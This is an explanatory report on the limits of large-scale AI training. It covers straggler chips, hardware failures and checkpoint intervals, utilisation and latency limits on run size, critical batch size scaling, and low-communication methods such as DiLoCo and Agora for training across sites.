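Most large runs are synchronous, so every chip has to finish an update before any can start the next. In an all-reduce, the sum is incomplete until the slowest chip has contributed. Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *TRANSIT* with a job on 64 H100s in 16 servers. Reducing one server's network speed from 400 to 100 gigabits per second halved the whole job's throughput.

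Engineers call such slow participants stragglers. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,079 ByteDance training jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. The study used recorded operation times to simulate how fast each job would have run if equivalent operations had taken equal time. Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower, and the worst cases wasted 45% of their computing resources.

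Many of the delays came from uneven work. Some pipeline stages had more to compute than others, and some chips received longer texts, for which attention takes disproportionately long. Another cause was garbage collection, in which a program pauses to free unused memory. When thousands of processes pause at different moments, each pause holds up all of them. In these cases chips appear to be waiting for communication, but a faster network would not help. Faulty hardware was not a significant cause, and larger jobs were not delayed more than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues studied a cluster whose network had ample capacity and was carefully tuned, so communication may cause more of the delays elsewhere.

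### Broken chips

When one chip fails, the whole synchronous job normally stops, because the remaining chips lack its part of the model and the communication software requires a fixed list of participants. Engineers replace the faulty machine, and all the chips reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and optimiser state.

Llama 3's training had 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. One occurred every 3.1 hours on average, which is one per 50,700 chip-hours, or about once every six years for each chip. If chips fail independently at a constant rate:

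time between failures = 50,700 hours ÷ number of chips

That gives 3.2 hours for 16,000 chips and 19 minutes for 160,000.

Failure rates vary a lot between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean time to failure from Meta of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, while Llama 3's failure rate would imply about 50 hours for jobs of that size.

Saving checkpoints more often means repeating less work after a failure, but it takes more time. The Young–Daly formula, which the Apertus team used to choose its interval, balances the two:

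best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

The table applies it to Llama 3's failure rate, assuming that training stops for 30 seconds to save a checkpoint and that each restart takes five minutes.

| | 16,000 chips | 160,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| Best checkpoint interval | 14 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 7% | 23% |
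| Time lost to restarts | 3% | 26% |
| Total lost | 10% | about half |

The result for 16,000 chips is consistent with Meta's report that more than 90% of elapsed time went to useful training, a share called effective training time. Developers can raise this share by saving the model's state in the background and finding faults sooner. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that inspections detected many kinds of failure within 30 seconds, when the standard software would have waited about ten minutes. ByteDance achieved 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and Meta later achieved 95 to 97% on about 32,000.

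Restarts take longer on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. Finding replacement machines could take another five minutes, though keeping spare machines ready greatly reduced this. A full restart at the largest size took up to ten minutes. With an estimated failure every 18 minutes, ten-minute restarts would leave eight minutes in 18, or 44% of the time, for training, and some of that would go to repeating work lost in the failure.

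Meta addressed this by restarting only the part of the cluster that had failed. It divided the 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each training a copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and the other 11 continue. Once repaired, the group fetches the current parameters from a working group while the others train, and contributes gradients of zero to the update it missed. In a test, the whole cluster stopped for about three minutes per failure instead of ten, which would raise effective training time to 80%.

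The benefit of Meta's method depends heavily on the failure rate. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, which implies one every 51 minutes on 98,000 GPUs. At that rate, ordinary ten-minute restarts would leave 80% of the time for training, and Meta's method would raise this to about 93%. The method also changes how much text goes into each update. Salpekar and colleagues saw no lasting harm to model quality, but they could test this properly only on 256 GPUs.

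Utilisation figures leave out these losses unless the developer averages over the whole run. A cluster that runs at 45% utilisation between failures but loses 20% of its time to them averages 36%. Including the slow warm-up after restarts lowered Beam's average utilisation from 21% to 18%.

### Larger groups of fast links

Each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack has 14.4 terabits per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, and an 800-gigabit-per-second network connection. In each direction, NVLink is nine times faster than the network, as it was for the H100, but it now connects 72 GPUs instead of eight.

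Gherghescu and colleagues did calculations for a hypothetical model with 100 trillion parameters, with each layer split among 18 GPUs, too many for an eight-GPU server. One layer's forward pass would take 133 milliseconds of arithmetic and about 8 milliseconds of tensor-parallel communication over NVLink, or 16 if only NVLink's speed in one direction is counted. Over the network, the same communication would take about 150 milliseconds, longer than the arithmetic.

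The advantage is smaller for mixture-of-experts models. In a version of the same size that uses only two of eight experts per token, arithmetic time falls to 45 milliseconds per layer, but the chips still exchange gradients for all eight. This exchange takes longer than the backward pass, so the network between racks again limits training speed.

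## Is there a limit to how many processors can work on one run?

Meta's test on about 98,000 GPUs showed that communication had not stopped training at that scale. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a run could get if it had to finish within three months. With the hardware and methods of 2024, utilisation would start to fall at about 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The higher figure is about twenty times the estimated size of the largest run of 2026. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in time.

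A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 6.5 million H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $28 billion.

### What the calculation assumes

A direct test would take millions of GPUs, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator. It models the transformer as a stack of identical blocks that each multiply a token's vector by two large matrices. This leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens but keeps most of the arithmetic. For each size of run, the simulator searches for the fastest combination of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism.

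The main assumptions are:

- Developers train on 20 tokens per parameter.
- The GPUs sit in servers of eight, as in Meta's cluster, and never fail.
- Batches contain about 4 million tokens for a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP and grow with the sixth root of compute, so 64 times the compute doubles the batch size.
- Larger models have more layers, in about the same proportion as the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

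Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define the limit as the amount of training compute above which utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For models that don't use mixture-of-experts, this is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on H100s and 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the older A100s. The limit is lower on H100s because their arithmetic speed improved more than their bandwidth.

### Why utilisation falls

As runs get larger, the number of chips grows faster than the amount of work in each update. A run with a hundred times the compute needs a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same time. If both runs use 20 tokens per parameter, the larger run's model has ten times as many parameters, so an update with the same batch size takes ten times as much arithmetic. Each chip does a tenth as much work per update. If the batch size also grows with the sixth root of compute, each chip does about a fifth as much.

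When each chip has less work, it multiplies smaller pieces of the matrices. Multiplying two square matrices of width d takes about 2d³ operations. The chip also has to read both matrices from memory and write the result, which moves about 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter.

An H100 can do about 590 operations in 16-bit arithmetic in the time its memory takes to transfer one number. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes 2d/3 operations per number transferred, so d has to be at least about 890 to keep the arithmetic units busy. With smaller matrices, they sit idle part of the time, waiting for data.

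Splitting a layer across servers requires larger pieces of each matrix, because the network between servers is much slower than memory. Meta avoided this problem with Llama 3.1 405B by splitting each layer only among the eight GPUs of one server. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would have to split layers across many servers, because a batch doesn't contain enough text to occupy millions of chips through data and pipeline parallelism alone. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a server with eight H100s would then need a piece of the matrix about 26,000 numbers wide to maintain its speed.

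A developer can still go past this limit by buying more chips and accepting that each does less useful work. But extra chips don't reduce latency, the minimum delay before a message arrives or an operation starts.

### The latency limit

Epoch AI derives the latency limit in a few lines. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. With B tokens per batch, the number of updates is:

updates = 20N ÷ B

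The updates have to happen in order, so a run of length t leaves this much time for each:

time per update = t × B ÷ (20N)

Every layer has two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If many chips share each matrix, they have to exchange results after every multiplication before they can continue:

delays per update = 4 × layers

All these delays have to fit into the time for one update:

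4 × layers × latency ≤ t × B ÷ (20N)

Solving for N gives the largest model that developers can train in the time available:

N ≤ t × B ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI assumes a latency of 9 microseconds, 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a run of three months (t is about 7.8 million seconds). About half of the latency is the minimum time a GPU takes for even a tiny matrix multiplication, and the rest allows for communication between chips. With these values, the formula gives about 360 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

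That run would have 1.8 billion updates of 4.3 milliseconds each, and latency alone would take up the full 4.3 milliseconds. Latency matters little today because updates take much longer. In Llama 3's training, each chip took part in 512 tensor-parallel exchanges per update. At 9 microseconds each, these would add up to about 5 milliseconds of the 6.8 seconds each update took.

Compute rises with the square of N, so doubling the batch size or the length of the run quadruples the compute of the largest possible run. Halving the latency or the number of layers does the same. Training for nine months instead of three would raise the limit ninefold, but developers have other reasons not to train for that long.

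Training on more text per parameter lowers the limit. With 80 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the same compute trains a model half the size on twice as much text. Unless the batch also grows, this doubles the number of updates and reduces the latency limit to a quarter of its previous value.

### The critical batch size

Larger batches would therefore raise both limits, but only up to a point, as McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) explained in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. Developers want the gradient averaged over all possible training text, but a batch gives only an estimate of it. When the batch is small, most of the estimate is noise from the particular examples in the batch, so doubling its size makes each update much more useful. When the batch is very large, the estimate is already accurate and more text hardly changes it.

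The change happens at roughly the gradient noise scale:

noise scale ≈ variance of the gradients of single examples ÷ squared length of the average gradient

McCandlish and colleagues also worked out how batch size affects the data and the number of updates needed to reach a given loss:

data = minimum data × (1 + B ÷ critical batch size)

updates = minimum updates × (1 + critical batch size ÷ B)

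| Batch size, relative to critical | Data needed, relative to minimum | Updates needed, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of updates. Making the batch ten times larger multiplies the data and compute by 5.5 but cuts the number of updates by less than half.

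In eight tasks, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. It ranged from tens of thousands of images for image recognition to millions of game steps for an agent that played Dota 2. The noise scale also rose during training, because the average gradient shrinks compared with the noise as a model improves, so it takes more examples to find out which way to move the parameters.

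Based on this pattern, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the loss that a model could still eliminate. Combined with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, this assumption implies that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of compute.

### How fast it grows

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found faster growth. They trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted how many updates each needed to reach a target loss at different batch sizes. With the amount of text fixed, enlarging the model hardly changed the critical batch size. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, the critical batch size grew with the amount of text:

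critical batch size ≈ 22.9 × D^0.47

Both D and the result are in tokens. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter definition than McCandlish and colleagues: the batch size at which training needs 20% more data than the minimum. By the formulas above, that is about a fifth of the batch size at which training needs twice the minimum.

Epoch AI calculates that this law would raise the utilisation limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. It quotes the law with a constant of 17.75 instead of 22.9, which makes little difference here. At the prices used above, a run of that size would cost about $4 trillion, so developers would run out of money before reaching the limit.

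Later work supports the exponent. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, used different data and training settings and also found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes using Zhang and colleagues' law in runs on up to 152 billion tokens, with batches kept at least 20% below the critical size as a precaution.

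Some researchers instead measure the optimal batch size, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed model and amount of text. In practice, very small batches also make the result worse, although McCandlish and colleagues' formula implies that the smallest possible batch is always best. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) replaces the data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula with one penalty for small batches and another for few updates. Fitted to existing training runs, the new formula implies that the optimal batch size grows with D^0.57. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a law, quoted by Bergsma and colleagues, that relates the optimal batch size to compute.

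The table applies these laws to 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3, and to the 260 trillion tokens that a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use, assuming 20 tokens per parameter.

| Law | Type of batch size | Growth with data | At 15 trillion tokens | At 260 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption | Critical | D^0.33 | 10 million | 27 million |
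| Zhang and colleagues | Critical (20% more data) | D^0.47 | 36 million | 140 million |
| Schaipp | Optimal | D^0.57 | 19 million | 96 million |
| DeepSeek | Optimal | about D^0.65 | 82 million | 530 million |

These laws can't all be right, since DeepSeek's optimal batch size is larger than Zhang and colleagues' critical batch size. The laws are also extrapolated a long way. Zhang and colleagues' largest runs used about 25 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of the amount in the last column.

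Measurements on larger runs are less clear. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from different points in their training. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes to find the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. For both models, this batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens.

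If the critical batch size does stop growing there, even Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption is too optimistic. But the test may have been too short to tell. At 17 million tokens per batch, 2 billion tokens are enough for only about 120 updates, and larger batches have even fewer updates to recover from the change. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test could give higher values.

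They also found that the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. This weakens the case for the theory behind Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's growth assumption, but not the case for the existence of a critical batch size.

Because the critical batch size is small early in training, developers can start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way, using 43% fewer updates than the original run and reaching a slightly lower loss.

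### Optimisers that tolerate larger batches

Most of these laws come from experiments with Adam or its variant AdamW, and a different optimiser could change them. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a test of a newer training method on 10.4 billion tokens. Batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens all reached nearly the same loss, differing by at most 0.004. Under Zhang and colleagues' law, the critical batch size for that much text is about 1.2 million tokens.

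The best-studied alternative is Muon. Adam adjusts each parameter separately, whereas Muon adjusts a whole matrix at once, about equally strongly in every direction. The company Essential AI compared Muon with AdamW in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), using models with up to 4 billion parameters and batches of up to 16 million tokens. Muon needed less text to reach the same loss, and its relative advantage did not shrink as batches grew. In a smaller comparison, *Muon* (2025) found that the optimizer needed about half as much compute as AdamW and that its saving in text increased with batch size.

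The evidence is mixed. In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), Muon's advantage narrowed at the largest batches in tests on a model with 320 million parameters. But even an advantage that stayed constant as batches grew would help, because halving the text needed also halves the number of updates at a given batch size.

### Other ways to raise the limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware and other kinds of model. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimate for Zhang and colleagues' law. All figures are for three-month runs on H100s.

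| Change | Utilisation starts to fall at |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Mixture-of-experts model | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues' batch sizes | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips and latency ten times lower | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| DeepSeek's batch sizes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

Reducing latency and speeding up links together helps much more than doing either alone. Latency is harder to improve. Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware performance since Nvidia released the V100 in 2017.

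Shallower models would help because layers must run one after another, while many chips can work on different parts of a wide layer at the same time. In the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, a tenfold increase in parameters came with about 1.9 times as many layers. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions, the batch size grows by about the same factor, so the effects of more layers and larger batches roughly cancel. If developers kept the number of layers constant while batches grew, the latency limit would rise by many orders of magnitude.

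It isn't clear how much worse such wide, shallow models would be. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a 151-million-parameter model fourfold, once by widening it and once by adding layers, and the two versions responded to larger batches in the same way. That is encouraging, but both versions were much smaller than models with trillions of parameters.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert processes only some of the tokens in a batch, so its matrix multiplications are smaller and use the chips less efficiently. To make up for this, the batch has to grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of experts, assuming each token uses only one. With 64 experts, it would have to be at least eight times larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume in their simulation that batches can grow this much, but they had little evidence for it.

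Smaller models trained on more text can also make better use of large batches. Bergsma and colleagues compared a model with 266 million parameters, trained on 80 tokens per parameter, with one with 610 million parameters, trained on 20. When both used large batches, the smaller model gave better results for the same compute and training time. Training on more text requires more updates, but it also raises the critical batch size, which partly offsets the increase.

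### Was the limit three years away?

In late 2024, Epoch AI expected developers to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years, but by its own figures it would take closer to four. The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10²⁸ requires a 400-fold increase, which takes 3.7 to 4.3 years if compute grows four- to fivefold a year. The three-year estimate fits better with the lower threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP.

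So far, growth has been close to that forecast. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, the record rose 19-fold in roughly two years, though mostly before March 2025. If the record grew 4.5-fold a year from Astra's level, it would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in autumn 2028. At about 1.6-fold a year, the pace since Grok 3, it would reach that level in 2033.

Reaching that size may not reduce utilisation as predicted, because two of the forecast's assumptions already look too pessimistic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's growth law gives batches of 9 to 10 million tokens for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, but Meta used 16.8 million. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assumed fast links only within servers of eight GPUs, whereas Nvidia now sells racks with fast links between 72. They calculated that faster connections between servers, already on sale in 2024, could raise the utilisation limit to about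 10³⁰ FLOP.

Other assumptions make the forecast too optimistic. It leaves out chip failures and the extra communication that attention requires, and it assumes 20 tokens per parameter, though many developers train on far more. Nobody has published a test on millions of chips, or a measurement of the critical batch size for training on anywhere near 260 trillion tokens. For that much text, the lowest and highest batch sizes in the table above differ by a factor of 20, which changes the latency limit by a factor of 400.

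## Can models be trained with much less communication?

A developer may want to train one model at several sites because no single site has enough chips, or enough power to run them. But data moves much more slowly between sites than within one. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts internet connection speeds at hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers in one data centre, and internet round trips at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Developers can build faster links between sites or change the training method to need less communication.

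### Ordinary training over dedicated fibre

Data parallelism is the easiest method to use across sites, because copies of the model exchange gradients only once per update. Suppose Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B at two sites, with 64 of the 128 copies at each. Each site would first add up its own gradients, so the sites would need to combine only two sums. By the ring formula, each site would receive half of the summed gradients (810 gigabytes) and half of the updated parameters (405 gigabytes) every 6.8 seconds. That would require about 1.4 terabits per second, about as much as four of the 16,384 chips can receive over their own network links.

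Distance adds little delay, since light covers 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds. Even that delay would be a serious problem for tensor parallelism, with its 512 exchanges per update, but not for a single exchange of gradients.

Large developers have trained across sites in this way. Google's technical report on its first Gemini models (2023) describes synchronous training on TPUs in several data centres, with data parallelism between large groups of chips. Meta's test used about 98,000 GPUs in four buildings. OpenAI spread GPT-4.5 over several clusters, but there is little public information on how the clusters exchanged updates.

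Smaller companies can now buy something similar. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart into one logical cluster. It uses 12 strands of dark fibre, which is cable leased without transmission equipment. *GeoPipe* (2025), however, calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centres impractical and adapts pipeline parallelism to slower shared links instead, though its test used only 64 processors at three sites.

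### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) is a method for sites without fast links. It divides the chips into groups, usually one per site. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, give the following procedure:

1. Every group starts with the same parameters.
2. Each group trains its copy for H updates on its own share of the data, with an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW. It exchanges nothing with the other groups.
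3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives its net change.
4. The groups average their net changes.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser applies the average to the starting parameters, and every group continues from the result.

For example, suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average decrease is 0.08, so simple averaging would give 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, so if the parameter moved down in earlier rounds too, it ends up below 0.92.

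Each exchange sends as many numbers as an ordinary exchange of gradients, but it happens only once every H updates. With H = 500, a run of 64,000 updates needs 128 exchanges, and traffic falls by a factor of 500. In the two-site example, average traffic would drop from 1.4 terabits to about 2.9 gigabits per second.

The original experiments used models with 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main one, eight groups trained a 150-million-parameter model and reached a perplexity of 15.02. (Perplexity is another way to express the loss. At 15, the model is as uncertain as if choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.) Ordinary training with the same compute and number of updates, using batches eight times the normal size, reached 15.30. With normal batches and eight times as many updates, it reached 14.72 but would have taken eight times as long.

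Adding more groups soon stopped helping much. Going from 8 groups to 64 used eight times the compute but only improved perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96. *OpenDiLoCo*, an open-source replication that trained a model across four countries, also found the method effective only in specific scenarios.

### Does the loss penalty shrink with scale?

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested DiLoCo on larger models. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, with changes exchanged every 30 updates. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with ordinary training.

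| Parameters | Ordinary loss | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Because loss falls slowly with compute, offsetting these increases in loss takes a much larger percentage increase in compute. In this study, the loss from ordinary training was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.048. At that rate, making up for a loss 1.1% higher takes about 25% more compute, and making up for one 0.3% higher takes about 6% more.

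The penalty clearly shrinks between 35 million and 2.4 billion parameters, but the evidence beyond that is weaker. The study's fitted curves imply that training with four groups should overtake ordinary training at roughly 4 billion parameters, but at 10 billion it was still 0.3% behind.

A single group has no other group to exchange with, so its advantage over ordinary training comes entirely from the outer optimiser, which a developer could also use at a single site. One group is therefore a stronger baseline than ordinary training. At 10 billion parameters, two groups match it, while four groups do 0.5% worse, a gap equivalent to about 10% of compute.

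DiLoCo may also ease the limit that the critical batch size places on the number of chips. Charles and colleagues found that it tolerates larger batches than ordinary training.

### Exchanging data without stopping

The original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, because the groups send everything at once and wait for it to arrive. If the two sites in the Llama example had a 10-gigabit link, they would train for 57 minutes and then wait 16 minutes for the exchange, leaving the chips idle 22% of the time.

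*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes to DiLoCo. The groups send a few layers at a time. They keep training while the data travels, then blend what arrives into their current parameters. They also send the change in each parameter as a 4-bit number. In simulations with models of 1 to 100 billion parameters, 1 to 5 gigabits per second was enough to keep chips computing 95% of the time, compared with 100 to 300 for ordinary training. The method needs extra memory for the starting parameters and the outer optimiser's momentum, but most of this can be kept in the servers' ordinary memory.

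The changes may depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports training a model with 1.5 billion parameters using the overlap alone, without sending the layers in turn. Training diverged within about 900 updates, and within 500 when the groups communicated more often.

Streaming DiLoCo still makes every group wait for the slowest. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this requirement. Each group sends its parameters to a central program, which waits briefly and then combines those it has received, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text. If a group fails, the others continue and it can rejoin later.

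In the longest test, eight groups trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, against 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Models with up to 9 billion parameters also came close to ordinary training, as did mixture-of-experts models. However, noise in these benchmark scores could easily hide a 0.3% difference in loss.

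The method's main advantage was that it coped better with failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, training with eight independent groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training, even when ordinary training could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. But each simulated chip failed once a year on average, about six times as often as in Llama 3's training. At Llama 3's rate, a cluster of nearly 900,000 chips would have as many failures as 150,000 simulated chips. In the simulation of that smaller number, the method did useful work 98% of the time and ordinary training 88%.

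Independent groups also make it easier to use spare or mismatched chips. In one test, the number of groups rose from four to sixteen for part of the run, which cut training time by 38%. Ordinary training with the same extra chips cut training time by only 20%, because it lost more time reorganising the cluster and exchanging gradients.

### Compressing what the chips send

Compression can reduce traffic further, most simply by using fewer bits per number. Going from 32 bits to 4 cuts traffic by a factor of eight, and the Streaming DiLoCo experiments showed no loss of quality from this in models with up to billions of parameters.

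Low-rank compression replaces a large matrix with two thin ones whose product is close to it. A 5,120 × 5,120 gradient matrix contains 26 million numbers, while two matrices of 5,120 × 64 contain about 655,000, 40 times fewer. The approximation leaves out part of the gradient, so each chip usually saves the missing part and adds it to the next gradient before compressing again. Low-rank compression makes each exchange smaller, but the chips still have to exchange data, with the delay that involves, at every update.

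Sparse methods send only some of the parameters or gradients each time. They work better with parameters because these change slowly, so a value from a few updates ago is still nearly right.

Reducing communication can lower model quality by varying amounts. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares DiLoCo with a compressed variant, using 128 local updates for both. With two machines, the variant sent 14 times less data, and perplexity was 35.5 instead of 35.4. With four machines, it sent eight times less data, but perplexity was 35.5 instead of 33.3.

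It is harder to avoid sending activations, because a chip cannot start on its layers without them. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes dividing texts of 132,000 tokens among eight GPUs. This was more than 20 times slower over 300-megabit links than over 100-gigabit ones. Models with 800 million parameters trained with compressed activations matched the perplexity of centrally trained ones.

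### Agora: pre-training over the internet

Agora, built by the company Pluralis Research, combines these ideas so that people can train a model on their own GPUs at home. Avraham and colleagues used it to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June 2026. The run used 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, and up to about 60 were active at a time. Machines joined and left throughout, but the run was usually full, and about two thirds of those that tried to join never got in.

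Agora divides the model into seven pipeline stages and keeps several copies of each. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the activations between stages take up 671 megabits. At the minimum connection speed of 200 megabits per second, sending them would take 3.4 seconds, while a typical machine needed less than 0.3 seconds for its computation.

To avoid this wait, Pluralis compressed the activations about a hundredfold. It built the network so that every vector of 5,120 numbers lies in a subspace of about 51 dimensions once the part that both machines already know is subtracted. The sender transmits only the coordinates in that subspace, and the receiver adds the known part back to reconstruct the whole vector exactly.

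No information is lost in transit, but the restriction limits the model, which would otherwise have had about 12 billion parameters instead of 8.6 billion. The model's loss stayed only slightly above that of a shorter reference run on a dedicated cluster. The reference run used the same compression, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines but not the effect of compression.

Copies of the same stage also need to stay similar. Each copy applies its own gradients, and every 20 updates the copies average a different 5% of their parameters in the background, so it takes 400 updates to average every parameter once. This uses 1/400 of the traffic needed to average all the parameters after every update.

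Agora processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. That is impressive for home connections, but the machines' combined peak speed was only that of about 40 H100s. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages itself, along with part of every other stage, on machines with data-centre connections. Only its own machines computed the averages, because a contributor dropping out halfway through would have disrupted the averaging for everyone.

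Some of the communication gets easier as models grow. Doubling the width of the network doubles the size of the activations but quadruples the arithmetic, so machines have more time to send each number. Coordination gets harder, however:

- More copies of a stage make failed exchanges more likely, and the copies can drift apart. Pluralis left the last stage as the bottleneck for this reason, although more machines would have made the run faster.
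- More stages add delay, because the activations return to a coordinating machine after each one.
- The shared directory that machines use to find one another slowed down when contributors joined. The number of machines doubled, but reading or writing an entry took 9 to 10 times as long.
- The time to average parameters in the middle stages rose by up to a factor of eight.

How fast a model learns also depends on how reliable the machines are. In tests with a model of about a billion parameters, learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round of averaging.

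### How far are these runs from the frontier?

Agora's run took 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, and by the rule of six, the 5-billion-parameter Decoupled DiLoCo run took about the same. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is roughly 30,000 times higher. To do that much computation in 40 days at the same utilisation, Agora would need a pool equal to about 1.2 million H100s. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a framework for models with over 100 billion parameters, but a large run also requires training on a great deal of text.

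For a developer that can get dedicated fibre, ordinary training across a few sites currently looks safer than DiLoCo. If DiLoCo's penalty at frontier scale were worth even 6% of compute, it would cost $60 million on a billion-dollar run. DiLoCo could become the better choice if the penalty disappears in much larger models, or if failures become so frequent that the time saved by training in independent groups outweighs the loss in quality. People without fast links face a different choice, because they can hardly train across sites the ordinary way at all.

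### Reinforcement learning on dispersed hardware

Reinforcement learning probably suits dispersed hardware better than pre-training does. Much of the work is generating attempts at a task, and each machine can do this without the others' output. It needs a recent copy of the parameters and sends back only text, scores and a few numbers per token.

Sending a site a new 200-gigabyte copy of a 100-billion-parameter model every ten minutes takes about 2.7 gigabits per second, and the site can distribute the copy over its own network. The site sends back much less data, since ten million tokens of attempts, at a few bytes per token, take up only tens of megabytes. Delays also matter less, because the model can still learn from attempts by a slightly older version of itself, though the benefit falls as that version gets more out of date.

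There is some practical evidence for this. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used contributors' machines around the world to generate attempts for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. But larger models are harder to run on such machines. A model that takes up 200 gigabytes does not fit on a consumer GPU, and splitting it among several homes would require sending activations over slow links. Data centres with a few servers each are therefore better suited to this work than home computers. The chips that compute the gradients still have to exchange them, so they need either fast links or a method such as DiLoCo.

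## Why can't chip makers simply produce more AI chips?

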